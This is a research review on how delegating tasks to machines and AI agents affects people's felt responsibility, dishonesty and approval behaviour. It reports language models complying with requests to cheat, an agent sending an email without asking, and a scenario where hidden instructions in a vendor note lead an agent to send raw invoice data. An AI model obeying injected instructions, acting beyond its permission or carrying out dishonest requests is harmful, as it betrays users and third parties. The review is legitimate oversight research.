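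The 41 people in the analysis judged the tone to be 101.5 ms earlier than it occurred when the ghost button preceded it, and 13.5 ms earlier when nothing preceded it, a shift of 88 ms. The shift was 105 ms in a separate group of 35 people who pressed a button themselves. People who neither acted nor gave an instruction showed almost as much binding as people who pressed the button.

Roselli and colleagues interpret this as vicarious agency for what the ghost button did, but it could also be an effect of timing. The ghost button always gave 250 ms of warning before the tone, whereas the baseline tone came without warning. They tried to rule out a learned association by sometimes changing the pitch, which made no difference to binding, but they never varied the delay. They argue that two outside events usually seem further apart rather than closer together, even when one causes the other. That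 argument would be stronger if their own experiment had included a light or a click 250 ms before the tone.

Roselli and colleagues also recorded two brain responses to the tone. The earlier one, the N1, was smaller when people had caused the tone themselves, but not significantly smaller after the ghost button. They take this to mean that people had no motor prediction when they watched the machine, which fits the comparator account. They report that the later response, the P2, was smaller in both groups, and suggest that watching a machine involves slower, more deliberate processing. The P2 averages for the ghost button are puzzling, though, because the P2 is normally a positive wave and the response was if anything more positive with the button (−0.57) than without it (−1.71).

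The participants never rated how much control they felt, because the researchers thought it would be odd to ask that about another agent's action. That oddness is a reason to doubt that binding measured a sense of agency here, since a person who would find the question absurd probably doesn't feel that they produced the tone.

Roselli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with Cozmo that is closer to what an AI agent does. People showed binding when the robot produced a tone by pressing a key, but not when it produced the same tone through a Bluetooth command. An agent that emails a customer also works entirely through digital commands, so the manager sees no key press and may see nothing at all until the agent reports that it has finished.

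Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues, in *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, tested whether it matters what people think the machine is. In their first experiment, people reproduced the interval between a key press and a tone when they, the experimenter or the robot Cozmo pressed the key. In a control condition, they heard two tones instead. Binding, the perceived shortening of the interval, was strongest for their own action, weaker for the experimenter's and weaker still for Cozmo's. With Cozmo, people seemed to fall into two groups, one of which responded as if to a person and the other as if to a pair of tones.

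The second experiment recruited 112 people and tried to create these two groups deliberately. Everyone first played a five-minute game in which they slid a cube towards Cozmo and pulled it back before the robot could tap it. For half, Cozmo seemed to act on its own and showed delight or disappointment at the result. The others could see the experimenter controlling it. Binding for Cozmo's key presses appeared only in the first group. In the second group, a Bayesian test favoured no difference between Cozmo and the two tones by about nine to one.

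This conflicts with the ghost button result, where binding occurred even though the button had no face, moods or history of playing games. The control conditions may explain this. Pascolini and colleagues compared Cozmo's key press with a tone that came before the second tone, so people had a warning in both cases, while Roselli's participants had none in the baseline. The toy robot experiment is therefore the better test of whether watching an action has an effect beyond that of a warning. However, its two groups differed in more than their beliefs. Those who saw the experimenter at the controls throughout also had a second person to watch and knew who was making the robot move.

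A robot that seems to have a mind of its own may increase binding between its actions and their effects, but such a partner also lowers people's ratings of control over their own actions. Together with Ciardo's results, the experiment therefore suggests that designers who give an AI agent a name and a cheerful manner could raise one measure of the sense of agency and lower the other.

### Where the measures agree

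| What the machine does | Binding | What people report |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over much of a person's own task | Weaker in the flight task and under heavy assistance | Less control over a robot arm, though some other studies found an increase |
| Could act in her place, but she acts | Somewhat stronger with Bobby | Less control with human, robot and virtual partners |
| Responds to her instruction | No usable comparison with acting herself | She caused the outcome if she specified it, and mostly did not if the computer chose |
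| Acts while she watches | Present for the ghost button, and for Cozmo when it seemed autonomous | Not measured |

The first row is the only one where both measures support the idea that machines weaken the sense of agency, and the people in it were still doing part of the task. The evidence that people feel less control when a machine could step in comes only from ratings, but several teams have found this effect with different partners. The evidence does not yet show that a person feels less agency when she tells a machine to act than when she produces the same outcome herself. It does give some reason to think that she will judge herself less of a cause when she leaves the details to the machine.

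None of the machines in these experiments planned the way an AI agent does. Bobby followed a fixed rule, the experimenter steered Cozmo by remote control, and the robot arm worked out a straight line to an object the researchers had chosen. The computer in Didion's general condition made a choice, but at random. An AI agent picks a customer and a tone to serve the goal the manager set. The manager might feel that the letter is more her own than a random movement would be, since it does what she wanted. She might also feel that it is less her own, if the agent's planning makes the agent seem like a rival cause.

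## Do people behave worse when a machine does the act for them?

Suppose the manager suspects that some customers on her list have already paid, but she needs cash this month and threats bring it in quickly. Threatening someone who may owe her nothing would make her uncomfortable. Researchers call the discomfort of doing something you think is wrong a moral cost. If delegation reduces this discomfort, people should be more willing to do wrong through someone else than to do it themselves. Researchers can therefore study delegation by watching what people do, without relying only on time estimates or ratings.

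An AI agent could ease the manager's guilt about threatening customers in several ways. She would not have to write the threats herself. She could tell the agent to bring in as much money as possible by Friday, without mentioning threats. If a customer complained, she could blame the agent. She would not always have all of these advantages. If she dictated the letter word for word, the agent would still put some distance between her and the customer, but she could hardly claim not to have known what it would say.

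Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, use the term more broadly. They argue that people pass up profitable lies partly to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest and partly to stop others from seeing them that way. Only the first motive is close to felt responsibility. If the manager becomes more willing to threaten people once she has an agent, she may feel less responsible, or she may feel just as responsible but expect to get away with it.

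### Getting another person to be selfish

Economists often study selfishness with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to share with another player, who must accept that amount. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either made this decision themselves or hired an agent to make it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

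In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) attribute this result to a spreading of responsibility, in which the dictator feels less responsible and the agent feels he is only carrying out orders. That would match the "socially pessimistic" hypothesis about commanders, with money instead of shocks. But the sums recipients received cannot show what anyone felt, because an agent who wants to be rehired has a good reason to share little whether or not his employer feels guilty.

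Delegation does not always leave recipients worse off. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let people choose whether to keep the decision or pass it to an agent. Recipients got less from people who kept the decision than from agents. Perhaps the most selfish people preferred to take the money themselves. If so, comparing people who chose to delegate with those who did not can be misleading, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

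Bartling and Fischbacher avoided part of this problem by letting only some dictators hand the choice to a delegate, while the rest had to choose themselves. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a dictator, a possible delegate and two receivers. Each group had 20 points, worth three Swiss francs each. The points could be split equally, or the dictator and the delegate could get 9 each and leave the receivers with 1 each. In half of the conditions, one receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

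| Condition | Dictator chose the unfair split | Dictator delegated | Dictator chose the fair split | Groups that ended with the unfair split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation, no punishment | 65% | Not possible | 35% | 65% |
| Delegation, no punishment | 66% | 17% | 17% | 80% |
| No delegation, punishment | 38% | Not possible | 63% | 38% |
| Delegation, punishment | 17% | 56% | 28% | 39% |

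The threat of punishment made delegation more than three times as common, and delegating protected dictators. Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the unfair split herself. When a delegate chose it, they took an average of 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the delegate. Dictators who delegated could expect to earn 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

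These dictators seem to have delegated mainly to escape punishment. When nobody could punish them, two-thirds took the larger share openly and few delegated. This doesn't rule out that delegating also eases guilt. The delegate might choose the fair split, so dictators who delegated to feel less guilty would have risked getting less money, and most were unwilling to take that risk.

When receivers could punish, they ended up with the unfair split about equally often whether or not dictators could delegate (last column of the table). Delegation changed only who made the unfair choice. Without punishment, unfair outcomes rose from 65% to 80% when dictators could delegate, but with only about 35 groups in each condition, that could easily be chance.

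In another version, dictators could hand the choice to a computerised die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. Dictators lost 2.98 points as punishment when the die picked it and 4.64 when they chose it themselves, so delegating reduced the blame even though the die has no mind. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) found that decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. These punishments measure how responsible other people hold the delegator, not how responsible the delegator feels.

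### Sharing a selfish choice with a computer

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) asked dictators about themselves. A dictator who decided alone could take €12 and leave the other player €2, or choose €10 each. In two other conditions, the dictator shared the decision with another person or a computer, and the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it.

The experiment matched the human and computer partners closely. Participants knew that the computer chose each option as often as a randomly selected dictator had in an earlier session with human partners, so dictators had the same reasons to expect a selfish partner in both conditions. A third person still received the partner's share of the money when the computer made the partner's choice, so the same number of people stood to gain.

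After choosing but before learning the outcome, dictators rated how responsible they felt on a slider from 0 to 100. They also rated how guilty they would feel if the unequal split went ahead. Kirchkamp and Strobel found no effect on either rating, and only a small, non-significant effect on what people chose.

In the highlights of the 2019 journal version, however, Kirchkamp and Strobel say that people made few selfish choices alone and more when they shared the decision with a computer, and that they behaved much the same with a human partner. These statements are consistent if the small effect on choices refers to the difference between a computer partner and a human one. On that reading, having a partner makes people more selfish, and it matters little whether the partner is a machine.

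In an earlier experiment by Dana and colleagues, which Kirchkamp and Strobel describe, 65% of dictators chose the selfish option when a human partner also had to agree to it, compared with 26% of those who decided alone. Sharing the decision may make the selfish choice feel less wrong, but people may also be responding to the lower average harm. With a partner, a dictator's selfish choice takes money from someone only if the partner agrees, whereas a dictator who decides alone is certain to take it.

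The responsibility ratings need some caution because Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility in a conference version of the paper, whereas the later versions report none. Participants also rated how guilty they would feel about an outcome that had not happened yet, and people may be bad at predicting their own guilt.

Some evidence suggests that people don't see machines as a good way to avoid responsibility. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which participants had to delegate a decision that affected a third party, either to another person or to an algorithm that copied how people had behaved before. Only about 27% picked the algorithm. Impartial observers also rewarded people more for delegating to a human, so participants may have chosen a human partly because they expected others to disapprove of using the machine.

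### Waiting for ChatGPT

Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave participants $10 to divide with a recipient and let them have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a code needed for the payment. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, yet about 35% of participants chose it. A control condition differed only in replacing ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program that did not seem to act for itself.

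Participants who involved ChatGPT gave recipients significantly less than those who didn't. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that delegating the transfer made keeping the money feel less wrong. But participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may have been the ones who already meant to keep more. Prosocial people, who generally care more about how others fare, were more likely to involve ChatGPT than people who care mostly about themselves. This result counts against the simplest version of that objection and fits Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation, because people who don't mind being selfish don't need an excuse. The prosocial people who involved ChatGPT could still have been the ones who felt most tempted that day.

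People who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to involve it. They may have involved it because they believed it could take some of the responsibility, or they may have come to believe this because it made keeping the money easier to justify. In either case, people can hold the AI more responsible without feeling less responsible themselves.

### Cheating by rule, by example and by goal

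Köbis and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on the subject and, unlike the experiments above, varied how precisely people had to say what they wanted. They used the die-roll task, in which a participant sees a die roll and reports the result. She earns one US cent for each point she reports, so she can earn more by lying.

In the first study, 597 Americans each had ten die rolls to report. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so a person who reported ten sixes earned 25 cents more than someone who reported honestly. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while the others had to delegate the reports to a simple program and differed in how they instructed it.

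| Method | What the participant did | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered each result | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Said which number the program should report for each of the six results | Every number matched | About 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports, showing no cheating, some cheating or a six every time | Picking the set with no cheating | About 50% |
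| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing the "maximize accuracy" end | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had not expected the drop from 95% to 75%. A participant who wrote a rule telling the program to report a 2 as a 6 could not deny having asked for a lie. Distance from the act may be enough to make some people cheat, even when they know exactly what they are asking for. But writing a rule also means making one set of choices in advance, whereas someone who cheats in person has to look at a particular roll and then enter a false number.

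Vague instructions may explain some of the further drops to 50% and 15%, because a participant could set the dial towards profit without ever saying that the program should lie. But the methods also differed in how many of the available choices counted as honest. One of the three datasets was honest, compared with one of the seven dial positions. Someone who set the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, close to the actual 15%. Anyone who chose the middle of the dial because they had no strong view counted as a partial cheater.

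People who used the dial clearly leaned towards profit, and random choices cannot explain the whole effect. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development says in a press release that between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in the goal condition cheated as much as they could. That is roughly 30 to 40% of everyone who used the dial, whereas random choices would put about 14% at the profit end. But the dial probably exaggerates how many people would have chosen to lie, and the 15% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many stay honest when they give an AI system a goal.

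In the second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Among those who did, honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when they could use training data or a goal, since these vaguer methods made cheating easier to deny. People who used these methods did take advantage of them to cheat, but about half of participants delegated whichever method they had.

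### When the instructions are in plain language

People usually instruct an AI agent in words, so the later studies are closer to the manager's situation. In the third study, 390 people reported die rolls themselves and also wrote instructions for a human agent and a chatbot to report on their behalf. They then said which numbers they had intended each agent to report. By this measure, people intended some cheating in about 25% of their instructions, similar to the share in the condition with explicit rules. Independent raters thought the share was about 40%.

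The participants' requests were much less dishonest than what Köbis and colleagues saw with the dial, even though a participant could have written "do your best for me" and left the rest to the chatbot. Perhaps people find it harder to ask for a lie in their own words, even evasive ones, than to choose a setting called "maximize profit". If so, the manager might behave better when she types an instruction than when she adjusts a collections tool with a slider between "accurate" and "firm".

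The study found no clear evidence that people asked a machine to cheat more than they asked a human. The fourth study found a small difference in a more realistic task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, knowing that a 35% tax on the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. The 695 people in the analysis intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average, and a human to declare 85.0%. The difference is statistically reliable but amounts to about two cents per dollar earned. People may therefore cheat more when they delegate a task than when they do it themselves, without caring much whether they delegate to a machine or a human.

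The people and the machine that carried out the instructions differed far more than the instructions did. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to hundreds of new participants, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer had intended, and to GPT-4, a language model by OpenAI. The researchers did not reveal whether an instruction was originally written for a human or a machine.

| Request for full cheating | Human agents who complied | GPT-4 |
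|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax declaration | 26% | 61% |

In the tax task, when the writer wanted to declare nothing, human agents and GPT-4 each declared the full income 35% of the time. Human agents declared part of the income in 39% of cases. GPT-4 did so in only 4%, and when it didn't declare the full income, it nearly always declared nothing. Human agents were therefore no more likely than GPT-4 to refuse the request outright, but they were more likely to comply only partly.

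Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also complied with most requests for full cheating in both tasks. In the die-roll task, the rate was 79% for Llama 3.3 and 98% for the other two. Warnings about honesty reduced compliance somewhat. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting the rolls and came at the end of the user's own instruction, but a dishonest user is unlikely to add it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the gap between humans and machines may be different for newer ones.

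The gap matters for delegators because a human executor can limit the harm an order does. If the manager tells a colleague to threaten everyone on the list, the colleague may leave out the regular customers or soften the wording. She may have come to rely on this and give rough orders, expecting somebody sensible to interpret them. An AI agent that complies fully would turn the same rough order into more harm than she is used to causing, and this could happen even if she felt as responsible as before.

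### Does more cheating mean less felt responsibility?

Vague instructions may lead people to cheat by making them feel less responsible. The die-roll results fit this explanation, but they also fit others.

Someone who turns the dial towards profit may be preparing an excuse in case anyone challenges her, namely that she only chose a goal and the program did the rest. She can do this while privately feeling entirely responsible. The experiments by Bartling and Fischbacher show how strongly people respond to the prospect of blame. Participants in the die-roll task had some reason to think about blame, since they saw the rolls on a computer screen and could guess that the researchers had recorded them.

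She may also have a weaker grasp of what will happen. In the goal condition, the program changed randomly chosen rolls until their total reached a target that depended on the dial. A participant who chose a middle setting could not have known which rolls it would falsify, and might not have pictured it falsifying any. To check understanding in the training-data condition, Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what the program would do with each dataset. The most common expectation was correct, so widespread confusion is unlikely in that condition, although some people may still have misunderstood.

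Participants may also have taken the dial as permission. When researchers offer a setting called "maximize profit", people may reasonably think that using it is part of the task. Changing the labels to say how far the program should prioritise profit made little difference to the results, but those labels also present profit as a legitimate goal. If so, participants feel responsible for their choice but don't think they have done anything wrong, so they have no guilt for delegation to reduce.

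The remedy would depend on which explanation is right. If the manager gives vague orders because she wants an excuse, a record of what she typed and knew might stop her. If she has not pictured the consequences, showing her an example of the letter her order will produce might help more. If she feels the outcome has nothing to do with her, neither remedy is certain to work.

Asking people how they felt could help choose between the explanations, and Köbis and colleagues did this. At the end of the first study, participants rated how guilty they felt about their bonus, how responsible they felt for the choices in the task, how much control they had and how much they feared punishment. In the later studies, participants rated how guilty and responsible they felt when delegating. The researchers report finding no clear interpretation of these measures.

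If vagueness led to cheating by weakening felt responsibility, people who used the dial should have rated themselves as less responsible than people who wrote rules. The lack of a clear pattern is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the groups also behaved differently. Most people who reported in person had been honest, while most people who used the dial had asked for some cheating. Guilt could depend on both what people did and how they did it, and the two effects could cancel out. To separate them, researchers would have to compare people who had caused the same false report by different methods.

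People rated their own responsibility in two of these experiments with machines. Kirchkamp and Strobel found no difference in their later versions, and Köbis and colleagues found nothing they could interpret. Tontrup and Sprigman found a link between responsibility and behaviour, but they measured the responsibility people gave to the AI. The evidence that delegation can make people behave worse is much stronger than the evidence that it does so by making them feel less responsible.

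In both the die-roll and the tax experiments with language models, 74% of participants said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves next time than give it to a human or a machine. This preference also fits poorly with the idea that delegating is a relief. It was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it.

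## When does approving an AI agent's action make the user feel responsible for it?

An approval step is a compromise between delegating a task and doing it oneself. If the manager's agent shows her the letter and waits, she has to decide whether to send that particular letter. She made no such decision when she only told the agent to chase the unpaid invoices. In the approval steps considered here, the user clicks to approve instead of signing her name, and the agent does not act if she doesn't respond.

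Approval steps differ in at least four ways, and each could change how responsible she feels.

| Feature | Two versions of the manager's approval step | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| What she sees | "Send email to customer?", or the whole letter and the date when somebody last updated the ledger | If she knows what will happen, she cannot tell herself later that she had no way of foreseeing it |
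| Number of options | A single "approve" button, or buttons to approve, refuse and edit | An outcome may feel more like her decision if she could have chosen something else |
| Frequency | One prompt a week, or fifty a day | Frequent prompts may make approval a habit that takes little thought |
| Scope | This letter, or a plan to chase every unpaid invoice | A plan is closer to her own goal, but it tells her less about any one customer |

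Of the studies from 2026 discussed here, only the experiment on the number of options asked people how responsible they felt for an outcome. The others recorded what people approved, what they would have preferred or how much control they thought they had.

### One option or several

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flight videos. In every flight something went wrong, such as a change in the weather, and the drone handed control to the supervisor, who had seven seconds to pick one of six actions on the screen or reject them all. One group could select any of the six. For the other groups, what looked like an AI system had greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one to choose from.

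For the first nine flights, the correct action was always among the remaining actions. On the tenth, every action led to a crash. The supervisors then rated several statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." Because they rated their own responsibility, the ratings measure felt responsibility.

Supervisors with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. Supervisors with one action also gave lower ratings for having caused the crash or been able to prevent it. Faas and colleagues conclude that participants felt responsible "only when they had a meaningful choice", which is too strong, since a lower rating doesn't mean they felt no responsibility.

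A standard approval prompt offers the user one action to accept or reject. Whether this resembles the one-action condition depends on what rejecting the action would achieve. A supervisor with one action could reject it, but that left the drone in trouble, and people rarely did so. If the manager rejects the letter, the customer does not receive it, so she has two options that make a difference and is closer to the supervisors with two actions. Her position would be more like the one-action condition if the director had insisted that every letter go out today.

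The results suggest that adding a third or fourth option does little to make people feel more responsible. By contrast, people in Barlas's piano-chord experiment reported more control when they had more keys to choose from. Both findings could be right, because each extra option may make people feel more in control without making them feel more responsible for the result. The drone experiment, which had about 70 people in each group, may also have missed a small increase in felt responsibility.

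The difference in responsibility ratings could reflect the supervisors' experience on the first nine flights as well as the options they had on the last one. Supervisors with one action made better decisions on those nine flights than the others, because the AI had left them only the correct action. The final crash must have looked to them like the AI's first mistake. Supervisors with more options had crashed more drones through their own choices, and some may have had those crashes in mind when they rated their responsibility.

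People with several options felt more responsible for the tenth crash, even though nobody could have prevented it. A designer could exploit this by adding an option that makes no difference, or a plainly bad one, so that users feel they have chosen. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and against making the overseer a scapegoat.

The one-action group felt less responsible, but it is unclear whether that responsibility shifted to anyone else. In the shock experiments, executors felt more responsible when commanders felt less responsible. In the drone experiment, the number of options did not significantly affect how responsible people held the AI's developer. Faas and colleagues state in their abstract that judgements of the AI did not change either, but they report a significant difference in those judgements between the groups with one and six actions.

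### Approving work that one cannot evaluate

Supervisors with one action also felt they had known less, giving lower ratings to statements such as "I could have foreseen the crash of the drone." Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she contributed to it and understood enough about what she was doing. An approval button makes the user a contributor, since nothing happens without her click, but she may not understand what she is approving.

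In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check an agent's work before accepting it. They asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run. In one of these, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

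Participants corrected the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases. They did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum in 65 cases, so laziness does not seem to be the main reason so many mistakes remained. In 23 cases, however, the extra checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code, were too general to expose the mistake. In five others, participants produced a result that revealed the mistake but did not realise what it meant. In 34 of the 43 cases where the mistake remained, participants still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

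Several participants said they had accepted code they did not fully understand. One understood what the program should produce but not how all of it worked, so they ran the tests and moved on. Dissanayake and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between authorship and responsibility, because users must answer for work they did not write and may be unable to evaluate. They argue that leaving the final approval to the user is "not sufficient to establish meaningful human responsibility".

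The argument is about whether users can answer for the code. The experiment supports it by showing that people confidently approve faulty work. But the researchers did not ask participants how responsible they felt for the mistakes, and their evidence on responsibility comes from interviews. In an earlier round of 12 interviews, one person said that letting something else act for us could be bad "in terms of being responsible for our actions". This is a general worry about delegation and does not describe how a particular approval felt.

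Users who are confident that they checked an AI agent's work could feel either more or less responsible for it. Suppose a manager approves an agent's letter asking a customer for a payment he has already made. If she thinks she has checked the letter properly, she may regard it as hers and be ready to defend it. When the customer proves that he has paid, she may feel worse than if she had never looked, because she had the chance to catch the mistake. She may also decide that nobody could have spotted it from what was on the screen. That excuse would be fair if the screen showed only the letter, but weaker if it also showed that the ledger was a week out of date.

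### Showing the consequences

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what the approval screen showed. In one scenario, which is close to the manager's situation, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who does not know where the file came from.

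The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and showed each type of screen to 20 of them. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's original instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
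| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice scenario, the last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. Reviewers had to work out for themselves that this broke the user's instructions.

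Most of the fall in harmful approvals came from giving people more information. Organising the same information around the action's consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the harmful approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log (95% interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). For violations that depended on a link across several earlier steps, the two screens did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each. Half the requests in the study were harmful, whereas real users would see far fewer harmful requests and might pay less attention as a result.

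Hossain and colleagues measured decisions, comprehension, time, workload and confidence, but not felt responsibility, so the study cannot show that people who see the consequences feel more responsible for them. The inference account gives some reason to expect this, because the screen reminds the user of the outcome just before she acts. A person who approves the file after reading that it contains raw invoice rows also can't claim that she did not know. But she might come to rely on the screen and blame it for whatever it leaves out. Hossain and colleagues raise a related concern, that people may trust a confident summary even when it is wrong.

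### Acting without asking

People can also object to an agent's action even when they are satisfied with how well it did the job. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this "delegation regret". They watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer and can send messages and change files. The students gave it five tasks, including drafting and sending an email to a professor, and rated each task on several scales from 1 to 5.

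The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 students objected to this in their written comments, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Their ratings of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four. In one of those four, the agent had to identify which version of an assignment to submit and check that nothing was missing. The researchers had classed this task as higher-stakes than the email, but the agent only gave advice and the student could still check the answer.

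The students had initiated the email themselves. One acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it once it was written, but still thought that "there should exist a guardrail" so that a person could review it first and add or remove something. People may therefore treat an instruction to send a letter as permission to draft it, and expect to approve the sending separately. The manager might likewise say that she told the agent to chase the invoices but never agreed to this letter.

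Pochampally and colleagues emphasise that students regretted the action even when they thought the agent had done it well. The ratings only partly support this. Students rated the agent's success on the email at 3.70, above the midpoint but the lowest of the five tasks, so some of their unhappiness could have been about the email itself. The researchers also identified regret from students' comments rather than asking them to rate it. Nobody used a version that asked before sending, so the study does not show that a preview would have prevented the regret.

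It is also unclear whether students who regret delegating feel responsible. A student who regrets giving the instruction feels responsible, because she accepts that she caused the email to go out. One student, however, complained that the agent acted "without my permission", which attributes the decision to the agent, so she may not feel responsible. The researchers would count both as delegation regret. An approval step could make the second student feel more responsible, because she could no longer say that nobody had asked her.

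### Setting rules in advance

Users can also decide once for a whole class of actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with deciding case by case. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond anything the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

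One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had allowed eight of the actions, and participants decided on the other ten. A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind, they told the assistant to go ahead, to ask or never to do it.

Participants in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They let more unrequested actions through than the other groups did. The assistant could not carry out 40% of these actions in the rules group, compared with 54% in the group with the AI model and 60% in the group that reviewed everything. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the rules group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

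When participants with rules received a prompt about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for those who reviewed everything. This comparison is not quite fair, because people who had chosen "never" did not see the prompts they would have refused. But that cannot explain the whole difference, because participants with rules still approved 54% of unrequested actions if we count every action that skipped the prompt as a refusal. Yan assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomisation, but the difference in blocked actions was similar among those who joined earlier.

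People who had written rules may have felt that they had already done the careful part and treated the prompts as a formality. Yan did not ask them why they approved the actions. If this was the reason, it would matter for felt responsibility, because the user would have put her effort into a rule that settled nothing and given little thought to the approvals that determined what the agent did.

All three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between them, even though more unrequested actions went through in the group with rules. Participants gave these ratings before they saw a final list of everything the assistant had done, and seeing it might have changed some of their minds. They rated a statement about feeling in control in general, so the ratings are evidence about a judgement of agency but don't directly measure felt responsibility.

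### When the prompts keep coming

The largest set of figures on how people handle approval prompts comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic published the figures on 7 August to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check of the agent's actions, which would become the default for most individual and team subscribers the following week. In an update dated 22 October, it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic had a reason to present human review as unreliable, so other researchers would need to repeat the study before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

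Users approved 97% of the prompts about single actions. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the rate alone does not show that users were careless. To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. In each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

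Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They may have stopped reading as the prompts kept coming. But the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to plant the command. Repetition also cannot explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They were working in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than people do about their own files.

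Software practitioners describe similar habits in their real work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and then ran a survey in which 107 answered questions about permission requests. About a fifth (20.6%) said they approve by default, and a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, but few of Anthropic's testers noticed a dangerous command. The two samples differ, but people may also overestimate how carefully they read.

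Habit affects some requests less than others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely when a request would let the agent write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. Seeing the agent make a mistake can also restore attention, though perhaps not for long. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had contained an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task without mistakes in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

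### One action or a whole plan

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. The two kinds of request differ in several ways, and Anthropic did not assign people to review one or the other, so the gap does not establish that people take a plan more seriously because it feels more like their own decision.

Agents ask users to approve plans less often than single actions, and a plan describes the work in terms closer to what the user asked for. It may also be more likely to contain something she dislikes. Rejecting a plan is easy because the agent has not started and can produce another version, so many users who reject one may want part of it changed rather than see any danger in it. Single commands are often technical, and a user who has accepted the plan may see each one as a detail she has already agreed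 to.

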